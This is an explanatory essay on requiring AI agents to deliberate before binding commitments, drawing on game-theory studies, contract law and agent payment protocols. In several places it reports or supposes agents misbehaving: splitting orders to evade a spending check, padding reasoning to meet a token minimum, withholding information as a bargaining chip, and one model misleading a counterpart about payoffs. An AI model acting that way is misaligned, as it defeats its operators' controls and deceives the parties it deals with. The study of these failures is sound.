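Besides leading a model away from a correct answer, thinking can harm a decision by biasing the search for evidence. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* describes an agent that settled on a guess while reasoning and then searched for evidence to confirm it. Without thinking, the same agent sent a neutral query and found the answer at once. Similarly, a purchasing agent that suspected a seller of fraud could search only for complaints.

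Reasoning may also make an agent less cooperative. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested this with a public goods game. Four players each have 100 points and either keep them or put them into a shared pot, which is doubled and split equally among all four. A player who contributes gets back only 50 of those 100 points, so a player always ends up with more by keeping them. But each player ends up with 200 points if everyone contributes, and only 100 if nobody does.

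GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 games when it answered directly, but in only 33 when it had to write 15 reasoning steps first. Asking it to reflect on its answer and respond again reduced contributions by 57.7%, though the request may have suggested that the first answer was wrong. Li and Shirado did not compare either method with filler text.

They also compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same companies, again over 100 games each.

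| Ordinary model | Contributed | Reasoning version | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | o1 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | DeepSeek-R1 | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 93% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the cleanest comparison because it is one model with thinking switched on or off, while the other pairs may also differ in training. Its cooperation fell the least among the models that had cooperated to begin with.

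Whether keeping the points is a worse choice depends on whom the agent serves and how many rounds it plays. A self-interested user would want the agent to keep its points in a single game with strangers. Over ten rounds, though, groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 players. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners, but everyone earned less as the number of o1 players rose.

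In one of the other games, which was closer to haggling, a partner offered the model some of 100 points, and neither got anything if the model refused. The lowest offer GPT-4o would accept was 10 points on average, compared with about 7 for o1, a difference that was not quite significant. DeepSeek-V3's minimum was also 10, but DeepSeek-R1's was about 22. Reasoning therefore did not consistently make models more or less likely to accept an offer.

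Later work casts doubt on a general link between reasoning and selfishness. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) covers 25 models in 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. The company that made a model was the best predictor of how much it cooperated.

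According to *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), reasoning models respond more strongly to their partner's behavior than models without reasoning. Unlike the other models, they also cooperated every time in a game where cooperating was in their own interest. Both results fit the explanation that reasoning makes models follow the payoffs more closely, whether or not the payoffs reward cooperation.

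Agents can also misjudge the payoffs when they reason. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examines agents that could help one another without losing anything themselves. Some still withheld information and described it in their private reasoning as a bargaining chip, although sharing freely was the best policy.

Removing the reasoning does not reliably solve the problem. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning cooperated 87% of the time when it had no record of earlier rounds. With the longest record, it cooperated 25% of the time, and results varied widely between sets of runs. An agent that doesn't deliberate may therefore be less predictable as well as more trusting.

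### A fair test of a floor

As of early December 2026, no known study had tested the effect of requiring a minimum amount of deliberation before binding commitments. A fair test would measure how often the required step changes the agent's decision, whether the changes are improvements, and whether both effects are larger than those of filler text of the same length. Researchers would need offers with known right answers, which they could create by planting flaws in some contracts and leaving others sound.

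Suppose an agent considers 100 flawed offers and 100 sound ones under four conditions. These results are invented.

| Required step | Flawed offers accepted | Sound offers accepted | Right decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 90 | 150 |
| Filler | 38 | 89 | 151 |
| General warning about bad contracts | 20 | 70 | 150 |
| Check of specific clauses | 15 | 88 | 173 |

The warning changes at least 40 decisions but does not make the agent right more often. If the test had used only flawed contracts, the warning would have looked almost as good as the check. The check leads to 22 more right decisions than filler of the same length, so its benefit comes from what the agent thinks about rather than from the extra tokens.

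The warning could still be worth having if one kind of mistake costs more than the other. If accepting a flawed contract loses $4,500 and missing a sound one forgoes $500, the warning saves $90,000 and costs $10,000. But an instruction to refuse doubtful offers might achieve the same without extra thinking, so the test should include that instruction too.

Each offer would need many runs, because agents sometimes change their minds between identical attempts. Ri and colleagues used 32 runs per prompt with thinking and 32 without. The offers should also include close calls, since required deliberation can't improve the decisions of an agent that already handles every case correctly. The researchers should score what the agent does, not how thoughtful its reasoning sounds. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) recommends studying models' choices alongside their reasoning,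 after finding that the reasoning did not clearly account for some of the choices. It also found that models fairly often remark that they may be in a test, and an agent that suspects this might deliberate more carefully than in a real purchase.

Researchers could also adapt the transplant method that Okcu and colleagues used. They would replace the reasoning an agent wrote about a sound contract with reasoning that identifies a serious flaw, then ask for a decision. If the agent accepts just as often with either version, its decision does not depend on what it writes in the required step, and making that step longer is unlikely to help.

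## Which commitments should carry a minimum of deliberation

Even a check that catches bad contracts could do more harm than good if an agent had to run it before every purchase. It would slow down thousands of orders that the buyer could simply cancel. If it required a person's approval, that person might soon stop reading. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a law firm's analysis, warns that people who grow used to an agent may approve its transactions without vetting them carefully. Five questions can help to pick out the commitments that need a deliberation floor:

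1. Can the parties undo the act, and at what price?
2. How large is the worst loss?
3. Does the act bind the agent's successors or third parties?
4. Will others commit themselves in response?
5. Does the situation fall outside the agent's training or authority?

This test combines ideas from economics, bargaining theory and contract law. Its results are judgements, not experimental findings, and no law or company is known to use the test.

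The cost of undoing a purchase matters more than its price. An agent that orders $2,000 of filters and can cancel for a 5% fee risks $100. An agent that books a non-refundable hotel room for $300 risks the full $300, so the booking needs more care even though it is cheaper. A right to cancel helps only if the buyer discovers the mistake in time. A buyer who sees on delivery that a pump has the wrong voltage can return it, but a buyer who learns in winter that the pump can't withstand frost may be too late.

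The worst loss from a commitment can be far larger than its price. A software subscription for $50 a month might include a clause that obliges the customer to cover any legal claim against the supplier. An agent that judged the stakes by the price would have no reason to read that clause.

When a commitment binds others, the people or agents who discover a flaw may have no power to fix it. If an agent signs a five-year supply contract for a factory, a newer model that takes over purchasing next year will inherit the contract, however bad it looks by then. The agent may also overlook harm to outsiders, such as customers whose addresses it agrees to share.

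If a seller has bought steel to fill an order, or a rival has answered a threat with one of its own, cancelling the order or withdrawing the threat no longer restores the earlier position. A mistake therefore does more harm when others respond to it. But delay can also do more harm in these cases, because the other side may commit first.

An agent learns in training how much thought a decision usually needs, and that estimate is least reliable in unfamiliar cases. But an agent can also exceed its authority in familiar cases. Proskauer describes a user who asks for running shoes under $100 and gets a £250 pair from the UK. Checking the price against the limit would prevent this and takes little thought.

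The agent has to weigh these factors against the harm from delay. A 20-second check does almost no harm when an airline is holding a seat for ten minutes, but the agent would lose the seat if the fare expired in five seconds. An agent that can't finish a required check in time should usually ask for longer or let the deal go, because the minimum applies only where a bad commitment would do much more harm than a missed one. The main exception is an emergency, when doing nothing is the more harmful mistake.

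### Six commitments compared

The table applies the test to six invented cases. The last column lists what the agent should work out, not how many tokens it should use, because extra text without a specific task has rarely improved decisions.

| Commitment | Price of undoing it | Worst loss | Binds others? | Others commit in response? | Unfamiliar? | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable purchase: $40 filter | Return postage | About $40 | No | No | Rarely | None |
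| Non-refundable purchase: $900 flight | Full fare | Fare and a missed event | No | No | Rarely | Compare date, place and total with the user's request |
| Multi-issue contract: 500 pumps | Damages for breach | Can exceed the $45,000 price | Often | Yes, the seller buys materials | Often | Work out what each unusual term could cost |
| Public ultimatum | Lost credibility | Talks fail, or the agent carries out a harmful threat | Sometimes | Often | Often | Work out what follows a refusal |
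| Irrevocable smart contract | Impossible | Everything pledged | Sometimes | Yes, the other side pledges too | Often | Run the code on bad outcomes as well as good ones |
| Locked instructions for a subagent | Impossible | No deal, or a costly conflict | Yes | Often | Usually | Test them against possible replies and include an exit |

Even a small minimum of deliberation is useful for the flight. Stern and Greenwood (2025), in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, imagine an agent that books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer with a conference in Paris, Texas. Comparing the booking with the request once would catch the error. The pump contract needs more deliberation because a term can look harmless until the agent calculates, for example, what it would owe if the factory took delivery a month late.

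### What agents already sign

A smart contract is a program that carries out the terms of an agreement. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate similar agreements in a board game. Two players cross a grid of red and blue squares, and each step uses up a chip of the square's colour. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, so on some boards neither can cross without the other's help. A player gets 20 points plus 5 for each remaining chip if it reaches the goal, and nothing otherwise.

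The players could promise to pay for each other's moves, but without a contract they broke an average of 32% of these promises. Wyse and colleagues therefore let them negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, a program transferred a chip whenever a player stepped on a square the contract covered. A player that owed a chip it didn't have scored zero immediately. In another version, the contract was the players' conversation, and a separate model read the conversation at each turn to decide whether it covered the move.

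On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 79% of games with automatic contracts, 61% with no contract and 46% with contracts in ordinary language. Both kinds of contract covered about 1.3 squares per player, but each player needed two chips from the other, so most still had to trade. Players with ordinary-language contracts traded less. When they turned down a trade, they cited the existing contract as a reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% for players with automatic contracts.

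The models accepted contracts 86% of the time on average, even though many of the contracts did not get them to the goal. A player could have caught the problem by counting the squares on its route that the contract did not cover. Wyse and colleagues did not test this check or vary how long the models thought, so the idea that it would help is an inference. They used six models from 2025 or earlier, each playing single games against a copy of itself, with no chance to renegotiate. Current models might notice the uncovered squares without a reminder.

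Wyse and colleagues add that precise contracts may do worse when the parties can't foresee every outcome. This is the main danger of an irrevocable smart contract, because the program will carry out a term even after events have made it absurd. A contract that pays a supplier when a shipment reaches the port will pay even if the shipment arrives ruined, unless someone provided for that case. The agent should therefore test the program on late, damaged and missing deliveries before pledging any money.

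### Ultimatums and locked instructions

An ultimatum is hard to classify. The agent can withdraw it with a single message, but its next threat will then be less believable. If the agent doesn't withdraw it, it may have to carry out a threat that hurts both sides. Ultimatums can also benefit the agent that makes them. In a third version of the contracts, players promised each other points for reaching the goal. On boards where only one player needed help, the stronger player gained a net 7.4 points on average when it made a take-it-or-leave-it offer. This is a correlation, so the ultimatum may not have caused the whole gain.

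The stronger player also did better when it knew more about the other. With GPT-4.1 on both sides, it negotiated a net 12.9 points when the players could see each other's chips and best routes, and 5.1 when they couldn't. Wyse and colleagues supplied this information, so the result does not show that thinking longer would uncover it. But an agent can correct some mistakes without new information. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 warned a counterpart that refusing its final offer would mean a score of 0, even though each player could reach the goal alone on that board.

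A rival could issue its own ultimatum while the agent deliberates, so preparation before the talks should count towards the minimum deliberation. The agent can estimate in advance what each side would lose from a refusal and decide whether it would carry out the threat. An agent that hasn't prepared should make an ordinary offer, which it can improve later without losing credibility.

Locked instructions are a harder case because the agent can't soften them, even if it accepts damage to its reputation. Suppose 500 pumps are worth $100 each to a factory, and its agent expects to pay $95 each after ordinary bargaining, for a total gain of $2,500. The agent could instead lock a subagent into paying no more than $90. The factory would then gain $5,000 if the seller gives way and nothing if the seller refuses. The lock is worthwhile only if the seller is more than 50% likely to give way, and a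 few minutes spent checking past prices might show that the seller has never sold below $91.

Waiting also carries a risk. If the seller can lock in its own price and prove it, it might use those minutes to lock in $99. The factory would then do best to pay, gaining only $500, which is still better than having no sale because both sides locked in incompatible prices.

This commitment deserves the most demanding minimum in the table, but the agent should finish deliberating before the seller knows that a negotiation is coming, or under a rule that makes both sides wait. The agent should test the instruction against offers that a simple price limit would handle badly. The pumps might be a better buy at $91 with free installation than at $90 without it, but the subagent would have to refuse the $91 offer. The instruction also needs a fallback, such as the simulated conflict that DiGiovanni describes,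 in case both sides have made incompatible demands. For most purchases, the agent could avoid the problem by giving the subagent a limit that the agent can still change.

### When a floor would do harm

Suppose an agent that monitors a factory sees signs that a pump is overheating. Stopping the production line costs $500 in lost output. If the fault is real and the pump runs for another 30 seconds, the damage will cost $20,000. The agent should stop the line immediately if the chance of a real fault is above 2.5%. A compulsory 30-second review would let the damage happen every time the fault was real. The agent can take longer to decide when to restart the line.

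The minimum should not apply to acts that keep options open, because it is meant to protect choices that the agent may need later. Examples include asking a seller for more time, putting a payment on hold and withdrawing an offer before the seller accepts it. If an agent notices an error in an offer it has just sent, a compulsory wait before withdrawing it could give the seller time to accept.

The exemption has to depend on what an act does, not on how cautious it sounds. Under the UN sales convention, rejecting an offer ends it, so the buyer can't go back and accept it. Stopping a furnace can let metal harden inside. Withholding a payment keeps the buyer's money available but could bankrupt a small supplier. An act should therefore qualify only if everyone it affects can recover easily, or if waiting would probably do more damage than acting by mistake.

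Lasting protective commitments, such as surrogate goals, don't need this exemption if the developer puts them in place before the agent starts work.

### How law sorts human commitments

European law gives consumers time to reconsider after they commit. The Consumer Rights Directive (consolidated text, European Union, 2022) lets them withdraw from most distance contracts, including online orders, within 14 days without giving a reason. For goods, the period starts on delivery. The buyer may have to pay for return postage and for any loss of value from handling the goods more than necessary to examine them. Heywood explains in *EU withdrawal buttons required for consumer online contracts from June 19 2026* that online traders must now also provide a two-step withdrawal function, so that leaving a contract is as easy as entering it.

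There is no such right for personalised or perishable goods, goods whose price follows financial markets, purchases at public auctions, or hotel rooms and car hire for a particular date. Many of these sales would be costly for the trader to reverse. A trader can't easily resell a made-to-measure door, and a buyer who could return gold after its price fell would be speculating at the trader's expense.

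These exceptions are a useful guide to where an agent needs to check before buying. A cooling-off period lets the buyer deliberate after the purchase, so an agent that buys without one has to deliberate beforehand. Only consumers have the right to a cooling-off period, so a factory's agent has to deliberate before every order unless the seller offers returns.

The directive also requires the trader to display key information, such as the total price, before a consumer places an online order, and to label the button "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. Otherwise, the order does not bind the consumer. The label may make a person hesitate, but an agent can press the button without reconsidering the purchase.

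The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act has a narrower rule, which protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent if that agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. A shopper who typed 1,000 instead of 100 into a seller's automated system could escape the order, unless the system had asked for confirmation. The shopper would have to report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and not have benefited from them.

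Stern and Greenwood read this rule more broadly. They imagine a shopping agent that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one and argue that its own user could reverse the purchase if the agent had provided no way to correct the mistake. They also ask how long a review period would have to last before such a purchase became final. The Future of Privacy Forum likewise applies the rule to purchases by a user's own agent.

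But the act refers to an error "made by the individual", and its official comments generally leave an electronic agent's own errors to the ordinary law of mistake. Under that law, as Stern and Greenwood describe it, a buyer can get out of the contract only if the buyer doesn't bear the risk of the mistake and either the seller had reason to know of it or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. A seller who regularly ships 100 mugs at a time might have no reason to suspect a mistake. The narrower reading fits the act's wording better, so a user shouldn't rely on the act to undo an agent's mistakes.

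In one situation, the act does protect a party that checks for errors. If two parties agree on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it. Suppose an agent orders 500 pumps but the message arrives as 5,000. If the seller alone skipped the agreed confirmation step, the buyer would not have to take the extra pumps.

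### Relabelling and splitting

A fixed list of commitments that require deliberation encourages people and agents to work around it. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that companies already limit the size of purchases their agents can make. If every non-refundable order above $1,000 required a check, an agent could split a $9,000 order into ten orders of $900. Training that rewarded speed might unintentionally teach it to do this. A seller could also call a sale a "reservation" and charge $900 to cancel it.

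The European directive addresses similar problems with rules that depend on the substance of a transaction rather than its form. If a consumer places one order and the goods arrive separately, the withdrawal period starts when the last item arrives, so a trader can't shorten it by sending a small part early. Consumers can't withdraw from an urgent repair they requested, but if a plumber who comes to fix a burst pipe also sells the customer a new tap, the right to withdraw still applies to the tap.

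A deliberation floor could work the same way. Ten non-refundable orders of $900 for the same job would count as one commitment of $9,000, and a reservation that costs $900 to cancel would count as a $900 commitment. This takes more judgement than a list, and a hurried agent may judge badly, so an operator could keep a short list for common transactions and apply the five questions to everything else. The operator would also have to decide which orders belong together. A factory that buys the parts of a single machine in ten separate orders is probably splitting a larger purchase, but one that buys $900 of replacement filters every month is not.

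## How a minimum could be enforced

A rule that an agent must check a contract before accepting it achieves little if the agent can skip the check. An operator can enforce the rule by making the model generate more text, or by having the software around the model hold back an acceptance until the agent has finished. Marketplaces and governments can make every party wait. Controls inside an agent's system can direct its thinking, but outsiders can hardly verify them. Outsiders can easily verify a waiting period, though it doesn't ensure that the agent uses the time to think.

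### Making the model keep thinking

A reasoning model ends its thinking by producing a special token, and then writes its answer. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to keep the model thinking, called budget forcing. Whenever the model is about to produce the token, the software blocks it and adds the word "Wait", and the model continues. In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry", then recounted after the added "Wait" and found three. The software can repeat this until the model reaches a minimum number of thinking tokens. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) describes a version that continues to an exact number.

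Budget forcing guarantees a minimum amount of text, because the software blocks the model from answering before then. At 100 tokens a second, a 2,000-token minimum adds at most 20 seconds. Whether the answers improve is less certain. Muennighoff and colleagues raised their model's score on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, or two more problems correct. The gains levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the end of the thinking too often could send the model into repetitive loops. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) varied the wording to avoid such loops, with phrases like "Alternatively" and "But hold on", but its 7-billion-parameter model still did worse after eight additions.

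In *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, Wu (2025) added "Wait" to four other models' answers to the same problems, and most answers stayed the same.

| Model | Accuracy at first | Accuracy after two "Waits" | Answers unchanged by the first "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3% | 15.6% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6% | 18.9% | 70.0% |
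| r1-distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 98.9% |

After the second "Wait", DeepSeek-V3 repeated its previous response word for word 87% of the time. Other answers changed back and forth. A model asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger answered wrongly, then correctly after one "Wait", then wrongly again after another. An agent that wavered like this over a contract would accept or refuse it depending on when the software stopped prompting it.

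Budget forcing also requires control over how the model generates text, which an operator has when running an open model. But according to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 rejects requests in which the operator writes the start of the model's response, so an operator can't insert a "Wait" that way.

A minimum can also count attempts instead of tokens. Sethi (2026), in *Don't Overthink It*, had a small model propose each action at least twice and act immediately only if the proposals matched. Otherwise, the model generated up to four or eight proposals and followed the most common one. On 50 grade-school mathematics problems, this method got two or three more right than a single attempt did. On a simulated household task, it succeeded 36.7% of the time, the same as a single attempt. The model can generate two proposals in parallel, so the delay is small. Matching proposals can still share a mistake,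 and when proposals for a contract differ, an operator would do better to ask a person than to follow the majority.

### More effort for tools that bind

To send an acceptance, the model writes a request to use a tool, and the operator's software carries it out. The software can therefore sort tools by how binding they are and hold back requests to use the binding ones. *MemTX* (2026), a memory system for agents, similarly blocks an irreversible action if the agent still has unconfirmed notes, and returns the reason. In its example, an agent can't issue a refund until it has confirmed or dropped its belief that the customer is eligible.

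An operator could use the same kind of gate to raise the effort setting. On Claude Fable 5.1, a new effort level takes effect from the next user message, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1*. When the agent tried to accept an offer, the software would block the acceptance, set effort to max and send a new message asking the agent to reconsider. The software could also add an instruction for that turn only, such as "work out what we would owe if we took delivery a month late".

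A higher effort setting makes thinking very likely but does not guarantee a particular length. Anthropic states that Claude always thinks at the two highest effort levels. Each response includes a count of the thinking tokens used, so the software could block any acceptance that followed fewer than, say, 2,000. That would create a firm minimum, though the model could meet it with padding.

The gate fails if one tool can do both harmless and binding things. An agent can use the same email tool to ask about delivery dates or to write "agreed, please go ahead", and the software can't tell these apart by which tool was called. The operator could screen outgoing messages for anything that sounds like acceptance, but would miss some. It is more reliable to agree with the seller at the start that only an acceptance sent through a particular tool is binding.

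### Splitting the acceptance in two

Higher effort lets an agent think more but doesn't require it to produce anything in particular. A commit tool would require specific statements by splitting an acceptance into two calls. In the first call, the agent records the exact offer in the operator's own system, where the seller can't rely on it. It must also state which alternatives it considered, what the worst outcome would be and how the buyer could get out. On the second call, the software sends the acceptance only if the statements are complete and the terms still match the record. No known system requires these three statements, but several designs from 2026 include much of the mechanism needed.

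*Agentic Transaction* (2026) treats an agent's whole task like a database transaction, which takes effect only if it meets set conditions. *Cordon* (2026) considers where to put such a check. A later check can cover more of what the agent has done, but may come too late to prevent damage. A check between the two calls can cover the complete contract while the agent can still withdraw.

Two calls create more opportunities for failure. If the connection drops just after the acceptance goes out, the agent may be unable to tell whether the seller received it, and a second attempt could buy another 500 pumps. The system in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) guards against this by recording each action under a unique key before contacting anyone outside. If the agent tries again with the same key, the seller's system returns the earlier result instead of placing a second order. This works only if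 the seller's system recognises the keys.

A commit tool can guarantee that the agent filled in the statements, but not that they are true or that they affected the decision. An entry such as "Alternatives: none suitable. Worst case: minor delay" would pass a check for completeness. Software can check the statements more thoroughly if they must include specific facts, such as a rival seller's price, the amount owed under a named clause and the number of the clause that allows cancellation. It could then look up the price and confirm that the clause exists. An agent that has already decided can still cite a poor rival offer to make its own choice look good.

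The agent should think before it fills in the form. Anthropic explains that a model forced to call a tool immediately writes its reasoning into the fields, which makes their contents worse.

### Holding periods

A holding period delays when a commitment takes effect. In a smart contract, a timelock blocks an action until a set time has passed, and the contract can let someone cancel before then. In an ordinary sale, the buyer and seller could agree in advance that an acceptance becomes binding after two minutes unless the buyer withdraws it.

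A mandatory delay guarantees a minimum time before an agent commits, but it holds up sound deals as much as flawed ones. It achieves nothing if nobody uses the time, so an operator should assign a task for that period, such as a review by a second agent or a message to the buyer.

The right to cancel is also worth money. If the market price of a pump falls from $90 to $88 during the holding period, the buyer can cancel, order again and save $1,000 at the seller's expense. Such a price drop within two minutes is unlikely for pumps but quite possible for copper or shares. A seller who faces this risk may charge for it or insist on being able to cancel too.

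Facts can also change during the wait. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads that a data snapshot has passed its tests and is ready for release. Before the agent acts, someone might add a harmless audit record, or the snapshot might fail a new test. Either event changes the version number, so software that stops the agent whenever the number changes would block the release even in the harmless case. Likewise, an agent buying pumps should recheck the price, stock and terms before its acceptance takes effect, but ignore a new photograph on the seller's page.

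### One purchase from start to finish

An operator can combine the effort gate, the commit tool and the holding period. Suppose a factory's agent, running on Claude Fable 5.2, is about to accept an offer of 500 pumps at $90 each. The agent generates 70 tokens a second, and the seller has agreed to a two-minute holding period. The token counts are invented.

| Step | Tokens | Seconds | Time elapsed |
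|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the offer and tries to accept | 350 | 5 | 5 |
| The software refuses and raises effort, and the agent thinks again | 4,200 | 60 | 65 |
| The agent records the offer and fills in the three statements | 700 | 10 | 75 |
| The holding period runs while a second agent reviews the record | 2,100 | 120 | 195 |
| The software rechecks price and stock, and the agent confirms | 140 | 5 | 200 |

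While filling in the worst case, the agent reads that the seller charges $150 a day for storage. If the factory took delivery 30 days late, it would owe $4,500. The agent can ask the seller to cap the charge before going any further. The second agent receives the contract and the statements but not the first agent's reasoning, so it is less likely to repeat a mistake. Its review takes 30 seconds and happens during the holding period, so it adds no delay.

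At Anthropic's price of $40 per million output tokens, the extra 7,140 tokens cost about 29 cents. If the model rereads 20,000 tokens of documents and messages for each of three extra requests, that adds another 48 cents at the full input price. The whole procedure then costs about 77 cents more than accepting at once and takes about 195 seconds longer.

The delay could easily cost more than the tokens. If the pumps are worth $100 each to the factory, it gains $5,000 from the deal, and a 1% chance of losing the deal costs $50 on average. The procedure would then have to prevent a $4,500 loss about once in every 89 purchases to pay for itself. Without that risk, once in nearly 6,000 would be enough. For an impatient seller, the operator could cut the holding period to the 30 seconds the second agent needs, reducing the total to 110 seconds.

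### A holding period for everyone

A rival can exploit an agent that has to wait alone. *Boomerang*, a protocol posted on the forum LessWrong in response to the problem of commitment races, makes all parties wait. They make their commitments through a shared system, such as the Ethereum network or a powerful international body, which records when each commitment was published. The protocol has four rules:

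1. Every commitment stays tentative for a fixed time *T* after publication, and nobody can shorten it.
2. Before *T* runs out, each party sends the system a coded decision to keep or cancel its commitment, and reveals the decision only afterwards. Anyone who learns it early can cancel the commitment.
3. A party can make its decision depend on another party's decision only if its own commitment becomes final later.
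4. A party can let an earlier commitment depend on its own later one, but the other party may decline.

The secrecy in the second rule prevents a new race. If parties could prove early that they wouldn't cancel, each would hurry to do so first.

In the post's example, Alice and Bob are playing Chicken and *T* is one minute. Each gets −100 for a crash, 10 for daring successfully and −20 for swerving. Alice commits to daring, and a second later Bob does the same because he hasn't yet seen her commitment. Normally they would crash. Under the first three rules, Bob can decide to cancel his commitment if Alice keeps hers. She keeps it, so he swerves, and she gets 10 while he gets −20.

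The fourth rule lets them do better. After 37 seconds, Bob thinks of a deal in which both cars stop, he publicly admits that Alice is the braver driver, and he pays her 1. He commits to this on condition that she cancels, and she cancels on condition that he keeps his word. Alice now scores 11 and Bob −1. *Boomerang* was also meant to help agents that make bad commitments because they had too little time to consider the consequences, which makes it the closest known proposal to a minimum amount of deliberation for all parties. But the protocol requires only the wait, so Bob could have spent his minute doing nothing.

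Bob could also keep his commitment and hope that Alice backs down, perhaps because he wants a reputation for ruthlessness. The author's main doubt is about adoption, because the protocol works only if committing through the shared system is cheaper, easier or more believable than committing elsewhere. In the *Boomerang* comments, a reader objected that Alice would simply make an irrevocable commitment outside the system, and the author accepted that preventing this would take "a crazy amount of cooperation". The post also leaves a loophole, since Alice could announce her decision and then pay a trusted proxy to encode and submit it. Nobody else would know the code, so nobody could use the second rule to cancel her commitment, and her announcement would be believable before the minute was up.

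### Markets that clear in batches

*Boomerang* still rewards Alice for publishing one second before Bob. A batch auction can remove nearly all of the reward for being slightly earlier. Most stock exchanges process orders one at a time as they arrive, so when public news raises a share's value, fast traders race to buy at the old price before sellers can withdraw their offers. Budish (2023), in *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions*, recalls that one company spent $300 million on a cable between New York and Chicago that cut the round trip for data from 16 milliseconds to 13.

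Budish, Aquilina and O'Neill measured these races using nine weeks of London Stock Exchange messages from 2015. Each stock in the FTSE 100 had about one race a minute. The races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and were worth about £2 each, but they accounted for 22% of trading in those stocks. Eliminating them would reduce investors' trading costs by 17%.

Cramton, Budish and Shim, in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), propose collecting orders and processing them together, for example every tenth of a second, at a single price. A faster trader then gains an advantage only from news that arrives just before the batch closes, when the fast can still react and the slow can't:

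share of news for which speed matters = time advantage ÷ length of the batch

A trader who is a tenth of a millisecond faster would have an advantage for only 0.1% of news. Even then, several fast traders would have to outbid one another, so being first would not win the trade.

Budish notes that trading programs in continuous markets must sacrifice error-checking for speed, and purchasing agents face much the same pressure. But a batch lasting a tenth of a second gives an agent time to generate only seven tokens at 70 tokens a second. If a careful agent takes 20 seconds longer than a hasty one, speed would matter for a third of news with one-minute batches and about 3% with ten-minute batches. Longer batches also delay everyone, and Budish lists the best batch length as an open question.

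Batches work best for standard goods, because a single price can't reflect differences such as the warranties on two pumps. They also don't force an agent to deliberate. They reduce how much an agent loses by taking its time, but it can still submit its order as soon as the batch opens.

### Signed mandates and the right to cancel

People can also do some of the deliberating themselves before an agent starts to shop. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how they can record their decisions in a mandate, a digitally signed authorisation. One mandate covers the purchase and another covers the payment. If the user is present, they see the final order and sign it. If the user is absent, the agent uses its own key to sign an order within limits the user signed in advance.

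The merchant must then check the order against every limit for the purchase, and the company that supplies the payment details must do the same for the payment. Both must run these checks in ordinary program code, even if they use AI for other tasks. A merchant would reject a £250 pair of shoes under a $100 limit, however little the agent had thought. Under UCP, a commerce protocol that can carry these mandates, the signature from the agent's side also covers the merchant's signature, so neither side can quietly change the terms afterwards.

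Mandates enforce the user's limits but don't require the agent to deliberate, and they can't block a bad clause that the user never thought to exclude. AP2 does let developers define new kinds of limit, as long as they specify how to evaluate them. A developer could use this to require a second agent's signed review, or a wait of at least 60 seconds between the merchant's signature and the agent's. AP2 advises that a user's advance authorisation should expire as soon as the task allows, but it would have to outlast any required wait, or the agent could never buy anything.

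If an agent skipped a required step, the law could add a penalty by making the contract voidable, which means that one party may cancel it. No known law makes a contract voidable because an agent thought too little. The European rule on order buttons and the US rule on agreed error checks are similar in that each can protect one party when the other has skipped a required step.

A rule requiring agents to deliberate should probably not protect a party whose own agent skipped that step. If a factory could cancel an order because its agent had hurried, it would profit from hurrying. It could order 500 pumps at $90 each, cancel if the price fell to $80 and keep the order if the price rose to $100. Giving the right to cancel to the seller instead would make the factory take more care, but the seller could then cancel whenever prices rose. A cancellation deadline of a day or so would limit this.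 Whichever side can cancel, someone has to prove that the agent skipped the step.

### Who can check

| Minimum | Operator | Counterpart | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced thinking tokens | Yes, if it runs the model | No | Only by inspecting the system |
| Higher effort for binding tools | Can check the setting and token count | No | Only by inspecting records |
| Two-step commit tool | Yes | Only if the operator shares the record | By inspecting records |
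| Holding period | Yes | Yes, with a shared clock | Yes, from timestamps |
| *Boomerang* | Yes | Yes, inside the shared system | Yes, inside the shared system |
| Batch auction | Yes | Yes, from the market's rules | Yes, from the exchange's records |
| Signed mandate | Yes | Yes, for the limits it receives | From the mandates and receipts |

Waiting is easier to prove than thinking because someone other than the agent can time it. If a marketplace timestamps an offer at 10:00 and lets no acceptance take effect before 10:02, the seller and a regulator can both know that at least two minutes passed without looking inside the agent or trusting its operator.

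A token count wouldn't prove to a seller that the buyer had deliberated, because it can include padding. Anthropic shows operators at most a summary of Claude's reasoning. Fable 5.2's stored reasoning works only in the account that produced it or a linked one, so a seller couldn't load a copy into an unlinked account. The buyer would also have good reason not to share readable reasoning, which might reveal that it would have paid $100.

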